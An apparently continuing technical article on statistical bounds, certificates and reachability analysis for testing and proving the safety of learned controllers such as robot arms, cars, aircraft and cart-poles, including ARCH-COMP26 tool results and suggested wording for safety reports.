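Here ε is the tolerated failure probability, 1 − β the confidence and d the number of adjustable values. For ε = 0.01, 95 percent confidence and ten adjustable values, the formula gives 2,600 runs. A neural network with 100,000 weights would need about 20 million, and training it is also not a convex problem. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore trains the controller by ordinary means and uses the scenario method only for a final linear optimization. If a tester is not adjusting anything, the simplest solution is to freeze the controller and draw new conditions,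 which requires only 299 runs.

Some simulators give different results for the same w. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this in two stages. The first stage runs the controller several times on each sampled task to get a lower confidence bound on its performance on that task. The second uses these bounds to put an upper bound on the probability that the controller does worse than a stated level on a new task.

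The controller can also change the conditions it meets, for instance if other drivers learn to cut in front of a cautious car. The guarantee in *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) holds for the distribution that produced the samples. If a new controller leads to a different distribution, the tester has to sample again.

All these guarantees have what *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes as two nested layers of probability. In the example, there is a 5 percent chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and even with a representative sample, 1 percent of runs may score below 0.2. More runs make both numbers smaller but never zero. If a single failure anywhere in W is unacceptable, the engineer needs a certificate that covers all of W.

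### Wording for a safety report

The table gives statements that an engineer could defend. D is the distribution of test conditions and S is the specification. The report must define D, S and W, and name the simulator.

| Evidence | Permitted statement |
|---|---|
| Guided search, 200 runs, no failure | "The search found no violation of S in W in 200 runs. With the same budget, it found a planted fault that affects 1% of random runs in 20 of 20 attempts." |
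| 200 independent random runs, no failure | "With 95% confidence, at most 1.5% of simulated runs under D violate S." |
| Importance sampling, 1,000 runs | "We estimate that 0.10% of simulated runs under D violate S, with a standard error of 0.014%. The effective sample size was 510." |
| Conformal prediction, 200 passes | "Averaged over repetitions of the whole test, the next run under D violates S with a probability of at most 0.5%." |
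| Scenario bound, 299 runs, lowest value 0.2 | "With 95% confidence, at least 99% of simulated runs under D have a robustness value of 0.2 or more." |

The first statement contains no failure probability because a guided search does not support one. The other statements apply only to the tested version of the controller.

The report should also give the length of a run, because the chance of failure over a period of operation depends on it. If a run lasts 10 seconds, an hour of operation is equivalent to 360 runs. If each run has a 0.1 percent probability of failure, and the runs are independent and follow D, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is 30 percent.

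## Certifying the whole uncertainty set

The bounds in the previous section all allow for some failing conditions. A certificate rules out any failures, so the tester also needs information about the conditions between those tested, such as a limit on how fast the robustness value changes, or the machine's equations together with the network's weights. If that information is wrong, the certificate is invalid.

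### A limit on the rate of change

Suppose the robustness value can't change by more than L per unit of distance in W:

|ρ(w) − ρ(w′)| ≤ L × ‖w − w′‖.

L is a Lipschitz constant of ρ, so a test with a positive value ρ(w) proves that every condition less than ρ(w)/L from w also passes. If these neighborhoods together cover W, the specification holds throughout W.

For example, suppose the robot arm that carries 0 to 3 kg had robustness values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5 in tests at 0, 1, 2 and 3 kg. If L is 0.5 per kilogram, the test at 1 kg covers every load below 2.2 kg and the test at 3 kg covers every load above 2 kg, so those two tests are enough to prove the arm safe. If L is 1 per kilogram, the four tests leave gaps between 1.6 and 1.8 kg and between 2.2 and 2.5 kg, and the tester needs more runs to close them.

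With more parameters, the number of runs becomes the main obstacle. A grid with 20 points on each of six axes has 20⁶ = 64 million points. At 30 seconds per run, that takes about 61 years, and even at a hundredth of a second per run it takes a week. If each parameter runs from 0 to 1, some conditions are still 0.06 away from the nearest grid point. With L = 5, the value at every grid point must therefore exceed 0.31. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of runs by 64.

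The other obstacle is finding L. Test results can show that L is too small but never that it is large enough. The steepest slope between the arm's neighboring tests is 0.4 per kilogram, so L must be at least 0.4, but it could be larger. An engineer who knows the equations can calculate a safe L, but it is often far too large. If one step can enlarge a small difference between two states by up to 10 percent, 200 steps can enlarge it by a factor of 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. This worst-case calculation ignores the possibility that the controller shrinks most differences. If the robustness value jumps, as it does when the mountain car barely misses the top, no finite L exists.

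### The Gaussian-process certificate

Ghosh and colleagues replace the rate limit with the Gaussian processes that already guide their search. That search combines a lower bound for each comparison in the specification, mᵢ(w) − √β σᵢ(w), into one lower bound on the robustness value. Their theorem says how large the multiplier √β must be for this bound to hold everywhere at once:

√β = B₁ + … + B_q + 4s √(1 + ln(1/δ) + I).

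Here Bᵢ limits the complexity of comparison i, s is the size of the measurement noise, and I, which grows with every test, is the information the tests so far have given about the comparisons. If the smallest combined lower bound over W is above zero, the specification holds for every w in W with probability at least 1 − δ.

The theorem covers functions that are weighted sums of kernel bumps, f(w) = Σ αⱼ k(w, wⱼ). The complexity of f is its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which is the square root of Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ), summed over all pairs. This norm is large for functions that rise and fall steeply within one length scale.

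The arm has only one comparison. If its simulator has no noise, the second term disappears and the multiplier is just B. With the four tests above and the earlier kernel (v = 1, ℓ = 1 kg), the lower bounds at three untested loads are:

| Load | Prediction m | Standard deviation σ | Lower bound if B = 2 | Lower bound if B = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 1.5 kg | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
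| 2.4 kg | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.05 | −0.06 |

The bound is lowest near 2.4 kg. Four tests certify every load from 0 to 3 kg if B = 2, but not if B = 3, because a function of that complexity can match all four results and still fail at 2.4 kg.

#### Where does B come from?

The test results give only a lower bound on B. The simplest function that matches the arm's four results has a complexity (norm) of 1.04, so B must be at least that, but it could also be 3 or 30. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reviews the known mathematical descriptions of this norm and finds them unsuitable for deriving upper bounds. It proposes a method that needs only a Lipschitz constant, but *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) argues that estimating that constant is about as hard as bounding the norm.

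Both papers concern a related problem, tuning a machine without ever trying an unsafe setting. Researchers working on that problem have started to estimate B from data. In *PACSBO*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024) estimate B separately for different parts of the search space, so that one steep region doesn't inflate it everywhere, and they tested the method on hardware. A falsification tool could use such an estimate, but its certificate would then also depend on the estimate's assumptions.

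Programmers often avoid the question by setting the multiplier to 2. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that apparently every earlier implementation of the best-known family of these tuning algorithms used 2 or another constant, and that the true function can leave the resulting bounds even in fairly easy cases. The theorem's multiplier can be much larger. With three comparisons, B = 2 for each, s = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and I = 21, it is 6 + 4 × 0.1 × √25 = 8.

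The probability 1 − δ accounts only for measurement noise, not for doubt about B. In the experiments by Ghosh and colleagues, w determines the whole trajectory, so there is no measurement noise, and the certificate is right or wrong depending on whether the assumptions hold. A tester who guesses B and then reports "95 percent confidence" is misusing the theorem.

#### The kernel and the minimum

The kernel must also suit the margin. The common kernel above can describe only perfectly smooth functions, so a margin with a kink or a jump, such as the reaching arm's closest distance to its goal or the mountain car's arrival time, has no finite B. The theorem assumes the kernel stays fixed, but most software keeps re-estimating the length scale from the test results.

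Finally, the certificate requires the lowest value of the bound over all of W. The downhill searches that Ghosh and colleagues suggest and DIRECT, a general-purpose alternative they mention, can both miss a narrow dip below zero. A miss does little harm when choosing the next test, but it invalidates a certificate. With six parameters or fewer, a tester could check the bound on a fine grid and account for its slope between grid points, since evaluating the model takes far less computation than running a simulation. This check is impossible for the braking car, which has 100 sensor readings.

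The paper's experiments certified no controller and found counterexamples for the reaching arm, both mountain-car controllers and the braking car. The paper doesn't report the values of B or δ it used. It proves that after enough tests, the lowest value found is within ε of the true minimum. For the figures above and ε = 0.1, this guarantee requires more than 230,000 tests.

### Dividing the set into safe, unsafe and undecided parts

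A single model of all of W does badly if the robustness value jumps somewhere. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, cut W into smaller boxes and fit a separate Gaussian process in each. Their method repeats four steps until it has spent the budget or classified every box:

1. Run some tests spread over each undecided box, then add more where the model expects low values.
2. Mark a box safe if the lowest plausible value in it is above zero, and unsafe if the highest plausible value is below zero.
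3. Cut each remaining box in two.
4. Keep testing the marked boxes occasionally, and return a box to the undecided ones if new results contradict its mark.

The F-16 autopilot experiment varied three starting angles. It ran 50 searches for each starting altitude, with 5,000 simulations per search.

| Starting altitude | Part-X searches that found a crash | Random searches that found a crash | Estimated failing starts per million | Lowest altitude in any Part-X run |
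|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 ft | 50 | 50 | 687 | −38.5 ft |
| 2,338.4 ft | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | −0.04 ft |
| 2,338.5 ft | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.06 ft |
| 2,350 ft | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 11.6 ft |
| 2,400 ft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 ft |

At 2,338.5 feet, the method found no crash but still estimated that about three starts in a million fail, with an interval from 0 to 9. This is more informative than "no failure found" because the tester learns that the result is inconclusive and which boxes to test next.

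The guarantee limits the volume of W that the method wrongly marks as safe, so a box marked safe may still contain a small failing region. The estimated failing volume is the probability that a uniformly random start fails. Pedrielli and colleagues write that it can be read as the probability that a counterexample exists, but at 2,300 feet the estimate is 0.07 percent even though counterexamples certainly exist.

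The proven part of the guarantee is also weak for budgets of this size. The theorem multiplies one factor for each marked box:

1 − (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1)/n,

where n is the number of tests in the box, α is a chosen error level and p is a probability taken from the model. With 40 tests and α = 0.05, the factor is at most 0.72. Ten such boxes bring the guaranteed probability below 4 percent. The useful intervals in the experiment come from the spread of the 50 repeated searches and not from the theorem, which also assumes that the kernel's settings are known in advance.

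### Enclosing every possible state

Reachability analysis uses the equations of the machine and the weights of the network instead of test results. König and colleagues applied it to their decision-tree controllers, computing for each step a set that contains every state the system could reach. To include an uncertain mass, the engineer adds it as a state variable that never changes.

The computed sets are larger than the true ones, and a small example shows how quickly the excess can grow. Let the state be one number x, with the next state equal to x + 0.5u, and let a tiny network compute the action

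u = −max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0).

This always equals −x, so each step halves x. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 after one step.

In interval arithmetic, each of the two maxima lies between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 1. The next state then lies between −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. This enclosure is 1.5 times as wide as the initial one, although the true set has halved. After ten steps, the enclosure reaches from about −58 to 58, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero. The enclosure grows because interval arithmetic treats the state and the action as independent, so it allows x = 1 together with u = 1, a combination that never occurs.

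There are two ways to tighten the enclosure:

- **Keep the connection.** On this interval, max(x, 0) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and max(−x, 0) lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5. Substituting these gives u = −x plus an error of at most 0.5. The next state is then 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.25, so it lies between −0.75 and 0.75, and the enclosure shrinks at every step.
- **Split the starting set.** With 20 intervals of width 0.1, plain interval arithmetic gives −0.55 to 0.55 for the first step, which is nearly exact. But 20 intervals for each of four state variables make 160,000 boxes.

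Current tools do both, mostly with polynomials in place of the straight lines.

### What the 2026 tools can prove

The ARCH-COMP competition also has a category for proofs about neural-network controllers, separate from the one for falsification tools. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmarks. The networks have at most about 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. They have up to six outputs, except in an aircraft benchmark where each network scores nine instructions to the pilot. The report describes the controllers of only two benchmarks, navigation and docking, as trained by reinforcement learning. Most of the others learned to imitate an existing controller.

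The table shows how many seconds each tool needed for a proof. "Smaller box" means the proof covers only part of the required starting set.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | no result | not proved |
| Navigation, trained on sets of states | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 33 | 7.6 |
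| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | no result | smaller box |
| Cart-pole | 4 | smaller box | undecided | no result | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | no result | smaller box |

Both navigation controllers steer a robot around an obstacle and have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. For the second, each training update used a whole set of nearby states instead of a single state. CORA proved the second controller safe about 180 times as fast as the first. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 640 boxes for the first controller and 25 for the second. Engineers who expect to need a safety proof should therefore plan for it during training.

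Difficulty depends on more than the number of state variables. CORA verified the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute, but no tool verified the cart-pole for the required starting set. The cart-pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 steps in which the enclosure can grow, and the pole must end within 0.001 radians of upright. CORA succeeded on the cart-pole only after the four starting ranges were each shrunk to 40 percent of their width, which leaves 2.6 percent of the volume.

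In the docking task, a spacecraft must stay below a speed limit that falls as it approaches its target. CORA's simulations looked stable, but its enclosure "explodes over time". Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear speed limit. The starting set probably contributes too, since the fastest start at the nearest corner is only 0.007 m/s below the limit, so even a slightly loose enclosure could cross it. JuliaReach proved the property when the range of starting speeds was half as wide.

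Even the successful proofs cover small sets. The cruise-control proof covers five seconds in which the lead car brakes with one fixed command. The controlled car starts at 30.0 to 30.2 m/s and the lead car at 32.0 to 32.2 m/s. Chou and colleagues tested a wider range, with speeds from 0 to 25 m/s and a lead car that could accelerate and brake freely. Proofs could cover more of that range if it were split into small boxes. About 156,000 boxes of the benchmark's size would cover all the speeds and following distances they tested, and checking them at half a second each would take less than a day of computing. But some of those boxes would fail the check, and letting the lead car brake freely would make each proof harder.

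A reader of such results should check exactly what the tool modeled:

- In the unicycle benchmark, a small error disturbs the vehicle's acceleration. JuliaReach treats the error as constant during a run, so its proof doesn't cover an error that changes.
- In the aircraft benchmark, based on ACAS X, pilots can respond to an instruction in several ways. The tools proved safety only for pilots who always choose the middle response, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer at that moment.
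- immrax assumes that the controller acts continuously, not at fixed intervals. Under that assumption, a pendulum controller that the other three tools proved correct fails.

The tools also use falsification. CORA first simulates random runs and attempts a proof only if none fails. The quickest counterexamples came from the corners of the starting set. With every uncertain starting value at its maximum, the airplane controller failed within seven control steps, and one of the two double-pendulum controllers failed within 18.

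The list of solved benchmarks has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach became up to 3.5 times as fast. Verification tools mostly cannot handle larger controllers. Manganaris and colleagues note that many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple type, and that work on verifying transformers and diffusion models, which many newer robots use, has only begun.

#### If nobody knows the equations

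Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, learn a model of the machine from data, use conformal prediction to put an interval around the model's error at each step, and use these intervals in reachability analysis. They also train the controller to increase the number of steps for which the safety proof succeeds. They tested the method in seven settings, including cart-pole and drone control.

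The result holds only with a certain probability, and long runs need a lot of data. If the claim should hold for an entire 50-step run with 95 percent probability, and the errors at different steps can be related in any way, the simplest safe calculation requires each interval to hold with 99.9 percent probability. Conformal prediction needs at least 999 recorded runs for that.

### Checking a map of recorded behavior, then searching

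*Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration* (Le, Shefin and colleagues, 2025) combines a formal check with a search. The method groups the states in recorded trajectories into a small number of clusters and builds a graph of how often the controller moves between them. Storm, a program that checks probabilistic models, then calculates whether the controller has at least the required probability of reaching its goal without entering an unsafe cluster.

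If Storm finds no violation, a search begins at the recorded states with the highest predicted risk. It shifts these states toward regions where five learned models disagree, which suggests that the recordings contain little data about those regions. It reports a violation when a learned risk estimate exceeds a threshold.

The paper proves that this combination misses an existing violation with a probability of at most δ. The proof rests on three assumptions:

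- Every unsafe trajectory either appears in the graph or begins in a cluster marked as risky.
- The risk estimate is accurate to within a fixed error for every state and action.
- The five models disagree about anything outside the recordings, except with probability δ.

The theorem can't certify a controller. Its first assumption contradicts the reason for the search, which is that recordings may leave out important behavior. A reachability tool overestimates the set of reachable states, so if that set contains no unsafe state, the controller is safe. A graph of recorded runs usually leaves out some reachable states, so finding no violation in it doesn't show that the controller is safe. The bound also doesn't depend on the search budget, so it is the same after one searched run as after a million.

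The experiments show that a check of the graph can find no violations in a controller that still has many. In two navigation tasks, Storm found between 5 and 11 violations per task, while the search found 94 in one and 86 in the other. With an added shield that acts on the predicted risk, Storm found no violations, but the search still reported 63 and 57.

Each violation counted in these results is a high risk estimate, not necessarily a run that ended in a collision, and the search may have shifted the state to one the controller never reaches. The graph can also raise false alarms. In a third task, insulin dosing, its clusters matched the controller's choice of action in only 37 percent of cases. Every finding therefore needs to be replayed from a permitted start. With that check, the graph is a good source of starting points for a search.

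### Which claim needs which assumptions

| Approach | What the tester must know | Largest case above | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a rate limit | a true limit L | one parameter; six would need 64 million runs | the specification holds for all of W |
| Gaussian-process certificate | B, the kernel and the exact minimum of the bound | no controller certified | the same, with probability 1 − δ over the noise |
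| Part-X | kernel settings; smoothness within each box | three starting angles | only a small share of W is wrongly marked safe |
| Reachability analysis | the equations and the network's weights | 12 state variables, runs of seconds | the specification holds from every start in the box, for that run length |
| Conformal reachability | representative recordings | cart-pole and drone tasks | the same, with a stated probability |
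| Graph and search | that the graph and the risk estimate miss nothing | two navigation tasks and insulin dosing | a list of suspicious states to replay |

Manganaris and colleagues also describe certificate functions, which they consider more scalable than reachability analysis but more specialized. The engineer looks for a function that is negative at every permitted starting state, is positive at every unsafe state, and never changes from negative to positive when the system takes a step. Such a function rules out failure for runs of any length. A neural network can learn a candidate, but someone still has to prove that the conditions hold at every state, which again requires the equations or a rate limit.

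For most learned controllers, a realistic aim is to certify part of W and search the rest. The tester first runs a falsifier over all of W, because a proof can't succeed on a region that contains a counterexample. The tester then uses a reachability tool to try to prove the requirement on a small box around the nominal conditions, and enlarges the box until the proof fails. An undecided result isn't evidence of danger, because the enclosure may be too loose. The tester uses the remaining simulation budget outside the proven box. For the cart-pole, the tester would report that CORA proved the requirement for 2.6 percent of the starting set by volume, under the benchmark's equations, and that the evidence for the other 97.4 percent comes from tests.
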